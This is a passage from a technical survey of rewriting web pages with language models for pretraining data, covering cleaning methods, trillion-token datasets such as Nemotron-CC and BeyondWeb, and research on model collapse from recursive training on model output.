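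The developers tested whether faithfulness matters for training by setting the three faithfulness rewards to zero. The generator's quality grades then rose quickly while the other three measures dropped. For the Gallipoli page, it wrote a long essay that dated the start of the operation to 19 May 1915, although the Allied landings began on 25 April. A 400-million-parameter model trained with such rewrites scored 19.5, slightly below the 19.8 achieved with rewrites from the untrained generator. The full method scored 21.7 and raw text alone scored 19.0, so removing the faithfulness rewards eliminated more than four-fifths of the gain over raw text.

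This is strong evidence that better-looking text isn't necessarily better training text. But the experiment removed the checks on meaning, structure and length together, so it doesn't show that invented content caused the loss. The loss could also come from, say, lists and code turning into uniform essays. On the five tests of world knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with REWIRE's rewrites (31.2) than with RePro's more faithful ones (29.8 and 30.3). The developers attribute this to facts that REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter generator added.

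### German pages just below the cut

German has far less good web text than English, so the pages that filters reject are more valuable. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe ELMOD, a 2.7-billion-parameter model for German and English from the research institute Fraunhofer IIS, built to run on phones and other small devices. They trained a classifier to grade German pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and kept those scoring at least 2 for ordinary training. Qwen3 8B rewrote each page scoring between 1.5 and 2 as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post, chosen at random. This turned 83.93 billion tokens of weaker text into 73.33 billion.

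To test the result, the team trained each model on 20 billion tokens of either rewritten or original text, never a mixture, and compared their average scores on German tests. The model trained on rewrites did as well as those trained on original pages with grades of at least 2 or at least 3, and clearly beat those trained on pages with a minimum grade of 1 or no minimum. These rewrites could therefore replace higher-graded original text, unlike REWIRE's. This agrees with Pieler and colleagues' finding that, in German, rewrites alone did about as well as a mixture.

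The test was easier than REWIRE's in some ways. Qwen rewrote only the best of the rejected pages, those graded 1.5 to 2, while more than half of the German corpus had grades below 1. REWIRE's rewrites also had to match the top tenth of an English pool, a higher standard than a grade of 2. The team didn't train a model on the original versions of the pages Qwen rewrote, so the exact gain from rewriting them is unknown. The training run was also short for a model of this size, at 20 billion tokens, or about seven per parameter.

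The rewrites were 13% shorter than their sources. Gold and colleagues suggest that the generator left out repetitive, colloquial and non-educational passages. They didn't check this, and a passage that a generator omits as non-educational when writing a textbook may contain the only useful fact on a page.

### Deleting noise instead of rewriting

Cleaning a page without rewording it avoids most of these risks. ProX, the program-writing cleaner from the previous section, uses a model with 0.3 billion parameters. In the RePro comparison, adding pages cleaned by ProX gained 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 points at the three model sizes. REWIRE gained 1.1, 0.5 and 0.2 points with a generator more than 200 times as large. At the two larger sizes, ProX therefore did about as well as REWIRE, even though only REWIRE could add information that wasn't on the page.

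RePro gained more than ProX at every size, by 0.6 to 2.1 points, so rewording seems to help beyond cleaning. The difference may partly reflect how many new pages each method supplied. Only 39% of the ProX pages that passed the classifier came from rejects, perhaps because removing menus and advertisements doesn't improve bad writing. Most of the text ProX added was therefore cleaned copies of pages already in the mixture.

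Yu and colleagues, in work from the same group as RePro, combined the two approaches in a 0.6-billion-parameter model called ReScraper. It starts one step earlier than the others, with all the visible text from the page's HTML and each line numbered. It first lists the lines that aren't part of the main content, such as menus and footers. Then it chooses one of four actions: keep the rest, delete more lines or phrases, discard the page, or rewrite it. Software carries out the deletions, so the model writes only a short list of line numbers for most pages, and all the text outside rewritten pages keeps its original wording.

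The researchers rewrote only pages that would otherwise be discarded. To make training examples for ReScraper, they used one model to find the main content and a 27-billion-parameter model to decide what to keep, trim or discard. If a discarded page had some educational value according to the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, RePro rewrote it, and ReScraper learned to imitate the rewrite.

The researchers then cleaned the same 18 million pages with each method and trained models of three sizes, without selecting the top tenth by quality. UltraX, another cleaner that writes programs, can also insert text. DataOrchestra sends each passage to one of several models, including a 4-billion-parameter rewriter.

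| Cleaning method | Tokens left (billions) | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.7 | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| FineWeb's rules | 5.2 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| ProX | 11.8 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| UltraX | 10.8 | 13.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| DataOrchestra | 13.6 | 14.6 | 25.6 | 30.7 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

FineWeb's rules came second for the smallest model but did no better than no cleaning at all for the largest. They left so little text that the largest model had to read it about eleven times, so strict filtering makes more sense when the crawl is much larger than the training run. ReScraper kept less text than the other model-based methods and still did best, so it probably also selected better text. Its scores are lower than those in the RePro comparison because the RePro experiments selected the best tenth of a larger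 pool. The ReScraper results don't show how its output would compare with strict selection from a bigger crawl.

GC-LLM, released in December 2026, goes further by using a large language model for both extraction and filtering. Given a written description of useful training text, the model reads a page's raw HTML and either produces training text or discards the page. Liang (2026) reports in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* that this yielded 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same Common Crawl pages. Models of 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters trained on this text had up to 12.9% lower bits per byte than models trained on text from either of those pipelines.

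DCLM's classifier keeps about a tenth of the text that reaches it, so removing it would give only about ten times as much text. GC-LLM yields more than that, so at least some of its extra text must have been lost in earlier steps, either during extraction from HTML or to the filtering rules.

Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so the GC-LLM team distilled its decisions into three small models that run in sequence: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. This cascade matched 94.6% of the large model's decisions about which pages to keep. It also lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1% for the two larger model sizes, perhaps because it can process many more pages. The team used it to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

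Whether GC-LLM counts as rephrasing depends on how much of its output is reworded. Liang describes the large model as transforming HTML into training text, which could mean copying the useful passages, rewording them or both, and the headline figures don't separate the two. The cascade is easier to classify because FastText sorts documents into classes and BERT models normally label text instead of writing it. Atlantic-CC therefore probably consists almost entirely of copied passages. If so, its 17.1 trillion tokens are raw text in the sense used here, and the lower bits per byte are evidence for better selection of web text, not for rewriting it.

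## Rephrased text in trillion-token training sets

Developers of large open models were adding trillions of rewritten tokens to their training sets while researchers were still comparing rewriting methods in small runs. The best controlled evidence at this scale comes from NVIDIA, whose 8-billion-parameter models scored about one point higher on average when rewrites replaced some of the raw text. Much larger models have since trained on rephrased text and perform well, but none of their developers has reported training an otherwise identical model without it.

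### Nemotron-CC

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) was designed to supply training runs of about 15 trillion tokens. Filtered sets such as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu were too small for this, with roughly 1 trillion and 0.2 trillion tokens left after near-copies were removed. The NVIDIA team kept 4.4 trillion unique tokens of raw text from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and added 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens.

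Three classifiers sorted the pages into 20 bands, and each page took the best of its three scores, so one classifier's approval was enough. The top band, about 13% of the text, counted as high quality, and the bottom seven bands, about 9%, as low quality. Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, rewrote the two groups for different purposes:

- For poor pages, the aim was to remove noise. The generator used WRAP's Wikipedia-style prompt and turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion.
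- For good pages, the aim was to get more text out of them. The generator wrote a Wikipedia-style version, a condensed version, a passage of extracted knowledge, a list of facts and a set of varied questions with answers. This turned 451 billion tokens into about 1.5 trillion.

The team left the pages in between, more than three-quarters of the text, as they were, for lack of time and computation.

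The synthetic total of 1.9 trillion tokens probably overstates how much the generator wrote. The team appended the questions and answers to a copy of the source text, and the question-and-answer part of the dataset contains 500 billion tokens, more than the source pages. With at most eight short questions per segment, the questions and answers alone could hardly reach that number, so the count probably includes the copied pages. If it does, the generator wrote closer to 1.4 trillion tokens.

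To test the rewrites, Su and colleagues trained four models of 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. These are average scores on nine tests:

| Web text in the training mixture | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Includes low-quality pages, raw | 52.5 |
| Same, with the low-quality pages rewritten | 54.0 |
| Mostly high-quality pages, each read eight times | 55.8 |
| Same, with four of the eight readings replaced by rewrites | 56.7 |

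Rewriting poor pages raised the score on a commonsense test from 36.9 to 41.6 but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2 to 47.1. The researchers suspect that the rewrites introduced some misinformation, but they did not check them for accuracy or faithfulness. The second comparison favours rewriting, because text repeated eight times in training has already lost much of its value. Each result also comes from a single run.

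The dataset's best-known result shows a larger gain. A model trained on its high-quality subset, made of 0.6 trillion raw tokens and 0.5 trillion tokens of question-and-answer text, averaged 60.1 on ten tests, compared with 57.0 for one trained on DCLM. Most of that lead probably comes from choosing better pages. In a separate experiment on 13 snapshots, a model trained on the high-quality pages picked by the three classifiers averaged 59.1 on the same tests, as calculated from the published scores, which leaves about one point for the rewrites.

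In a November 2026 paper comparing model architectures, Allen-Zhu and Li nevertheless name rewriting as one likely reason for the dataset's quality, and they say the idea came from their own biography experiments. They trained all 64 of their models on this subset because the seven-point gap between it and FineWeb-Edu was larger than the gain from the architecture they were testing.

Su and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. Their model averaged 64.7 and Llama 64.2. Their model scored higher on four tests and lower on six, and its five-point lead on MMLU accounts for almost all of the difference in averages. The comparison provides very little evidence about rephrasing because more than half of the model's training text came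 from other sources.

### BeyondWeb

*BeyondWeb* reports the largest gains and has the same first author as the WRAP paper, Maini. It comes from a company that sells data curation. In the post presenting the results, the researchers describe their curation platform as the company's product and invite firms that want to train models to get in touch.

In the main comparison, DatologyAI mixed 60% raw text from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus, with 40% synthetic text. After 180 billion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with *BeyondWeb* rewrites averaged 63.7% on 14 tests. Models of the same size scored 61.1% with NVIDIA's synthetic text and 56.6% with RedPajama alone. The *BeyondWeb* model matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens and that of the model trained with NVIDIA's text after 66.2 billion, which gives the advertised speed-ups of 7.7 and 2.7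 times.

Counting the computation for rewriting lowers the first figure only modestly, from 7.7 to about 6, because the trained model is large. This estimate assumes an 8-billion-parameter generator and uses Roberts and colleagues' count of operations. The baselines matter more, because DatologyAI chose RedPajama for its minimal curation, while the rewrites came from a selected part of DCLM. The 7.7 therefore includes the benefit of starting from better pages.

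The comparison with NVIDIA's text is closer, but it may also favor *BeyondWeb*. DatologyAI sampled all five kinds of NVIDIA rewrite in their original proportions, so only about a third was question-and-answer text, the one kind NVIDIA put in its high-quality subset. In the FinePhrase experiments, Niklaus and colleagues found that the other Nemotron-CC prompts scored below raw DCLM. They also tested two *BeyondWeb* prompts, for summaries and continuations, but these were the simple prompts DatologyAI used as baselines, so DatologyAI's full recipe still lacks an independent test.

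DatologyAI's smaller experiments have better controls. Each 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, half of them high-quality raw pages:

| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy, 14 tests |
| --- | --- |
| The same pages again | 45.5% |
| Fresh high-quality pages | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the same pages | 46.7% |
| Rewrites of ordinary pages | 48.6% |
| Rewrites of the same high-quality pages | 49.2% |
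| *BeyondWeb* rewrites | 50.4% |

Training on rewrites of the same pages scored 3.7 points higher than repeating the originals, while training on fresh pages scored only 0.7 points higher. DatologyAI concludes that well-designed rewrites can overcome the "data wall", the point where good web text runs out. That goes too far, since these runs used 20 billion tokens when trillions were available, and fresh pages add little to benchmark scores over such short runs. The generator had also been trained on far more text than the models that learned from its output, a problem the researchers acknowledge for their continuation experiment.

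DatologyAI reports that quality improves as the generator grows to about 3 billion parameters, and then hardly at all. Its claim about diversity matters more to large developers. In runs of up to 1 trillion tokens, the company reports that rewriting in a single style helped early and then levelled off, while a mixture of strategies kept helping. Hugging Face found no gain from mixing formats, but its runs were nearly 50 times shorter, so the two results are compatible. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in the claim about diversity, since a customer can write a single prompt without its help.

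### What open developers disclose

Several technical reports since December 2025 give figures for much larger runs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describe NVIDIA's models. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) comes from the Korean company Upstage, and *Motif 3* (2026) comes from another Korean developer. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) comes from Arcee, a customer of DatologyAI. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of models from the Institute of Foundation Models, unrelated to Kimi K2.

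| Model | Training tokens | Synthetic text disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 25 trillion | 2.1 trillion newly rewritten tokens, added to NVIDIA's earlier sets |
| *Solar Open* | 19.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion generated; synthetic share up to 64% in later phases |
| *Trinity Large* | 17 trillion, from a mix of 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion generated, about 6.5 trillion of it rephrased web text |
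| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Raw and synthetic web text together: about 49% of the first 15 trillion, 38% of the rest |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | About 70% from NVIDIA's released sets, which mix raw and synthetic text |
| *K2-Horizon* | 22 trillion for most of its models | About 10 trillion |

These figures measure different things, and only some count rewritten web pages. If all of Trinity Large's rephrased web text went into its 20-trillion-token mix, it made up about a third of the tokens the model was trained on, or roughly 5.5 trillion. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, rewrites are some part of about 9.3 trillion tokens of web text.

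Much of the 10 trillion tokens for *K2-Horizon* isn't rephrased text. Its developers had a little over 4 trillion tokens of NVIDIA's rewritten, translated and question-and-answer text available. If they used all of it once, it made up about a fifth of the models' training data. Most of the rest of the 10 trillion consists of worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and 3.2 trillion tokens that a model wrote after looking up relevant pages in a search index.

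NVIDIA has expanded its use of rephrasing since Nemotron-CC. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the team used a newer generator, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to apply the five prompts to the second-best tier of pages, producing the 2.1 trillion new tokens. It also translated pages from nine languages into English and rewrote the best of them. After training started, the researchers found that the quality classifiers had given high scores to translated advertisements and everyday conversations. Removing about 10.6% of the tokens from the released version slightly improved benchmark results. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes translating English web pages, mostly from Nemotron-CC, into twelve Indian languages.

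Other developers use rephrasing where good text is scarce, or reuse NVIDIA's rewrites. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose developers had a small model rephrase Korean web pages in Wikipedia and question-and-answer styles. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web text came mostly from NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. Its developers repeated the best raw pages and the rewrites for several epochs instead of using any medium-quality pages.

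*Olmo 3* describes a more cautious approach, which kept question-and-answer data out of the main training stage. Synthetic mathematics made up about 19% of a short second stage of 100 billion tokens. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to K2. Its abstract credits a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency to the combination of two new architectural components, greater sparsity, and "refined training and data recipes", so it's impossible to tell what any rephrased text contributed.

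Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI don't publish the composition of their pre-training text, so outsiders can't know how much of it is rephrased, which models rewrote it or what happened when the developers left it out. DatologyAI lists xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models whose developers report substantial use of rephrasing or meaningful gains from it, but gives no amounts for either. It is reasonable to infer that these laboratories use some rephrased text, but any estimate of its amount or effect is a guess.

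### Choosing a mixture from small runs

Developers who can't compare data mixtures at full scale have to predict the best one from small models. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes in detail the procedure used by Marin, an open project for training language models. The team collected 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion, and a search for copied benchmark questions removed another 14 billion.

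The team then sorted the documents into 200 buckets, one for each combination of 40 topics and five quality bands. They trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets, tested each model on benchmarks, and fitted a regression that predicts the score from the buckets' weights in the mixture. They used the regression to guide their choice of weights for the large run. About five runs per weight is enough to roughly estimate each bucket's value, but not how every pair of buckets interacts.

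This procedure can't measure how useful rephrased text is, because the buckets don't record whether a person or a model wrote a document. A rewrite and its source get the same weight if they fall in the same topic and quality band. NVIDIA is among the four organisations that supplied most of the tokens, so the pool probably contains a lot of rewritten text, but the weights don't show how much. Readers could estimate the share, at least roughly, from the token counts the project publishes for each dataset.

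*K2-Horizon* illustrates the danger of comparing data mixtures only by their scores in small runs. Its developers tested three mixtures in which web text, including rewrites, made up 23% to 37% of the tokens. In runs with 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture with the most instruction-style data averaged 40.5 on 13 tests, and the web-heavy one averaged 36.6. The developers then fitted scaling laws to 33 small models per mixture to predict the scores of a 31-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. They predicted 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one, and chose the web-heavy mixture.

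The prediction extrapolates the fits about 20-fold in model size and 340-fold in training length, and the developers did not check it by training the rejected mixtures at full scale. It is consistent, though, with Ardalani and colleagues' warning about small experiments.

### A twelvefold gain from better data

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates how much of the progress in pre-training from 2019 to 2025 came from better text. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public corpus for each year, trained models on many combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, newer data reduced the computation needed for the same result by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, and their sum explained 88% of the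 variation in scores.

Rephrasing probably accounts for none of the 12.0. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Patel and Han's example for 2025 is UltraFineWeb, which contains web pages chosen by a more sophisticated classifier. The gain they describe comes from larger crawls, better extraction and better filtering. They say they did not investigate whether synthetic data can expand a corpus without hurting the model.

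One also cannot multiply the 12.0 by Kang and colleagues' 5- to 10-fold speed-up, because their rewrites partly fixed problems in unfiltered text that better filtering also fixes.

The estimate also comes from very small runs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, as NVIDIA did, takes nearly 5,000 times as many operations. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. If they are right, cleaning text by rewriting it should help less at larger scale, although rewriting to avoid repetition could still be worthwhile.

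### Why a strong model is weak evidence

The larger the model, the harder it is to attribute its success to any one ingredient. Nemotron 3 Nano scored higher than Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model of similar size, on most tests of code and mathematics, but lower on MMLU. Besides the rewrites, Nemotron had a different architecture, 25 trillion training tokens, and synthetic data for science, code and mathematics. A Qwen model also generated the rewrites, so some of Qwen's knowledge may have passed into Nemotron.

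Wide adoption doesn't independently confirm that rephrasing works, either. Motif 3, *K2-Horizon* and the German-English model all used data from NVIDIA's released datasets, which are free, large and already sorted by quality. A developer might choose them for those reasons without testing whether the rephrased text helps.

Developers have not trained a second model that is identical except that raw pages replace the rewrites, mainly because doing so would take so much computation. Su and colleagues report that one 8-billion-parameter run of 1 trillion tokens took about 40 hours on 1,024 H100 processors, or 41,000 processor-hours. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion parameters for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, so a second version would need well over a hundred times as many operations. The large models do show that developers can train a strong model with trillions of tokens of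 rephrased text in the mixture.

Controlled tests take less compute when they start from a model saved late in training. Kimi Team ran such a test on the rewritten encyclopedic text for Kimi K2, and the rewrites raised factual recall. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA tested adding short-answer and multiple-choice questions based on Wikipedia articles during the last 100 billion tokens of training. The questions raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA from 40.2% to 50.2%, though some of them had the same format as the test.

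Another test of this kind found almost no difference between raw and rephrased text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, whose developers continued training from one checkpoint for 10 billion tokens each on raw pages from Nemotron-CC's high-quality subset, question-and-answer rewrites of the same documents, and a mixture of both. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 44.0% with raw pages, 44.1% with rewrites and 43.9% with the mixture. Raw pages did slightly better on MMLU and grade-school mathematics, so the developers used those.

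## Model collapse: training on model output again and again

Nearly all experiments on rephrasing stop after one round, in which a generator rewrites web pages and a new model trains on the result. Model collapse can occur when each new model goes on to write the training text for the next. Researchers agree that a chain of models trained only on one another's output gets worse, but they disagree about how much this matters when real text stays in the training set, as it does in most rephrasing recipes.

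### The language model experiment in *Nature*

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) defines model collapse as a process in which models' output pollutes the training data of later models. In early collapse, a model loses the rarest content, or tails, of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original distribution and often varies much less.

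Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and wikitext2, a small set of Wikipedia articles:

1. Fine-tune OPT-125m on the real articles. This lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34.
2. Cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and have the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64. The continuations form a synthetic dataset as large as the original.
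3. Fine-tune the next model on the continuations, starting from the best model trained on real text.
4. Have that model write the next dataset, and repeat.

The printed samples all continue a passage about the builders of medieval church towers. The sample from generation 0, which was trained on real articles, is still about church architecture but dates an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The generation 1 sample is about St Peter's Basilica, which it places in both Rome and Buenos Aires. The generation 5 sample lists 24 languages. The generation 9 sample describes jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

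The average damage was milder than these samples suggest. Shumailov and colleagues report a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say the perplexity curves in an earlier version of the Shumailov paper rose at first, then fell to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. A rise from 20 to 28 is 40%, which is within that range, so the first reading fits better, although it leaves the score of 34 unexplained. Either way, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning.

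In a second version, Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original articles in each new training set and found only minor degradation. People who cite the experiment often leave this result out, although this version is closer than the first to how developers use synthetic text.

The researchers generated text with five-way beam search, which probably made the collapse worse. This method keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step, so it favours highly probable text. The output was therefore narrower than the model's own predictions, even before any further training. Much of it was repetitive, as the list of languages shows. But when the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original setting, so repeated phrases can't be the whole cause.

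### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A much simpler model shows how variety can disappear without any poor decoding. Start with a Gaussian (bell curve) with variance σ². Draw 100 samples, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw 100 samples from that one, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood fit divides the summed squared distances from the sample mean by the number of samples n. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance shrinks each round:

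E[σ²(t+1)] = (1 − 1/n) · σ²(t)

With n = 100, that is 1% a round. After 70 rounds, 0.99⁷⁰ = 0.495, so about half the expected variance has gone.

Dividing by n − 1 instead removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. The theorem of Shumailov and colleagues uses this unbiased version, and the variance still goes to zero with probability one because the random changes multiply. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%, so a typical chain with changes of this size loses about 1% every two rounds, while a few lucky chains grow enough to keep the average constant. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what almost surely happens in one chain, since developers train one sequence of models and never see the average over many.

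The variance shrinks by a fraction of about 1/n per round, so with a million samples it would take some 700,000 rounds to halve. At web scale, this effect is negligible for common content, but it matters for rare content, which has few samples however large the corpus is. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million and the next model is trained on a million generated documents. If the generator reproduces every frequency perfectly, the chance that no document contains the fact is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 37%. For a fact that appears in three documents per million, it is 5%. Once a fact is lost, later models can't recover it without outside text.

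Biased sampling causes collapse much faster. If a generator undersamples unlikely text and this cuts the variance by 10% each round, about half the variance is gone after seven rounds, even with unlimited samples.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) tested which causes of collapse matter in a current language model. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate set of multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became more confident, and its accuracy on the fifth of answers it was most confident about fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The entropy of its next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are, fell by 60% over four rounds.

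Two ordinary settings caused this narrowing. The model trained on each answer twice, which pulled it towards that answer, and the researchers sampled the answers with a cut-off that drops the least likely tokens. On average, training a model once on exact samples from its own distribution does not push it in any direction. When the researchers removed the cut-off and trained on each answer only once, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in round 0 and 0.296 in round 4. They did a single run of that version, and five rounds is too few to rule out slow random drift. Still, much of the narrowing in such loops seems to come from settings that a developer can change.

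### Cutting the tail changes the scaling law

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, study how losing the tail of a distribution affects the benefit of more data. They assume that facts follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do, with the i-th most common fact appearing in proportion to 1/i^β. Their simplest student model is a lookup table that answers correctly about every fact it has seen and fails on the rest. Each fact has exactly one right answer, which the generator always gives, so the only defect of the synthetic text is that it omits every fact beyond rank k.

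When the student trains on T synthetic examples and takes a test on real ones, its error scales as

E ≈ T^−(β−1)/β + k^−(β−1)

The first term is the ordinary scaling law. The second doesn't depend on T, so more synthetic text can't reduce it. Ignoring constants, the second term is 0.01 when β = 1.5 and the cut is at the 10,000th fact. A billion real examples would reduce the error to 0.001, but synthetic examples stop helping much beyond about a million.

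A developer doesn't have to cut the tail deliberately. A generator trained on T₀ real examples has seen only the facts common enough to appear among them, so k is about T₀^(1/β). After n generations, each trained only on the one before, the error becomes

E ≈ T^−c + n · T₀^−c, with c = 1 − 1/β

Each generation therefore adds the same amount of error. By this formula, collapse sets in when n is much greater than (T₀/T)^c. With β = 1.5, the extra term matches the student's ordinary error after ten generations if the generators trained on 1,000 times as much text as the student, and after one if they trained on the same amount. So this kind of damage would tend to be hard to see in small experiments that use a generator trained on trillions of tokens, and it would be easier to see if the student also trained on trillions of tokens.

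The researchers also consider a tail that thins out instead of ending. Error then keeps falling, but more slowly, as T^−(β−1)/β′, where β′ describes the generated text. They describe β′ as smaller than β, but the formula gives a slower decline only if β′ is larger, which would mean that rare facts are even rarer in the generated text.

One experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text and then on text from successive generations of models. Another trained a small transformer to find greatest common divisors. The transformer learned new divisors in bursts as its training data grew. When it was trained on another model's answers, it learned fewer divisors, which fits the idea that model output lacks the tail of the original data distribution.

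Adding real text lets the lookup-table student's error fall again after a plateau. If real examples make up a share π of the data, the plateau lasts for about k^β/π examples, and error then falls as it would with the real share alone. In the example above, with a 10% share, the plateau lasts until about ten million examples. The researchers note that this recovery is weaker when a question has several possible answers, as in ordinary text.

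### A floor from a small synthetic share

A second paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about mixing real and synthetic data. It proves that even a small synthetic share can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The paper gives 1% as an example, and a later review, *Context Collapse* (2026), gives 0.1%. Neither number is a threshold, because in the theory any fixed share of synthetic data above zero leaves a permanent error.

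This paper assumes linear regression, in which the student fits one vector of weights that turns inputs into answers. Real answers follow the weights w, plus noise, while synthetic answers to the same kinds of question follow w + δ. The examples are not marked as real or synthetic. With unlimited data and a synthetic share p, the student learns the weights w + pδ. Its squared error on real data is then p² times that of a student trained only on synthetic examples.

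The permanent error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% it is only a ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone. A developer would notice it only after the ordinary error had fallen that low. At a share of one third, it is about a ninth, which is a much more serious problem. The theory also predicts that collapse usually gets worse as models get larger, until a model has more parameters than training examples.

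The two papers reach different conclusions about mixing because they assume different defects. In the first, the synthetic text omits rare facts but contains no wrong answers, so real text can fill the gaps. In the second, the synthetic answers are systematically wrong, and the student model has to average them with the right ones. The second paper also assumes that the error in the synthetic data doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, which would be true of a fixed generator that keeps making the same mistakes.

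### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) question another assumption of many collapse experiments, that each generation's text replaces everything before it. In practice, the existing web remains when a new model comes out, so they compared replacing data with accumulating it.

Researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. In each later round, they trained a new model from scratch, either on stories from the previous model alone (replacement) or on the original stories plus all the generated ones (accumulation). Test loss rose round after round with replacement, for every model size and sampling temperature they tried, but stayed the same or fell with accumulation. By the eighth round of replacement, the largest model's output included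 nonsense such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

The models trained on accumulating data also had more training text, so the researchers ran a control in which the synthetic dataset grew at the same rate but contained no original stories. Loss still rose, though more slowly.

Estimating an average from T noisy measurements is a simple example. Call the expected squared error of the first estimate 1. The first model generates T new measurements scattered around its estimate, and the next model estimates the average from those. If each new batch replaces the old data, every round adds 1 to the expected squared error. If the data accumulate instead, the newest batch is only 1/i of the data in round i, so it shifts the estimate by 1/i of its own error and adds 1/i² to the expected squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64.

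| What each new model trains on | Error after 10 models | Error after 100 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The previous model's data only | 10 | 100 |
| The previous model's data only, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Real data plus all models' data | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that in linear regression, too, the error has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. They call this avoiding collapse, but the synthetic data can still do harm. In the averaging example, the error ends up 64% higher than it would be without synthetic data.

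The experiments are also limited because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" text was already synthetic and probably had few rare patterns to lose. When the researchers repeated the comparison with image models trained on 200,000 photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the damage without stopping it. The generated faces kept major features but lost details such as glasses.

Training each model on all the accumulated data also requires ever longer training runs. *Collapse or Thrive* covers the case where real and synthetic data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample. Loss then worsened gradually. This may be closer to the situation of a developer whose computing budget grows more slowly than the web.

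Even a little outside data can change the long-run result in simple models. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, studied exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian, and found that one outside data point may be enough to avoid collapse. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) suggests this might work in all cases, but the Gaussian example supports a more modest reading. If every round adds one fresh real sample to the 100 generated ones, the expected variance settles at about two-thirds of its original value instead of heading to zero. However, two numbers describe a Gaussian completely, and the facts on the web have no such short description, so one real page can't bring back the contents of the others.

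### Eight meanings of collapse

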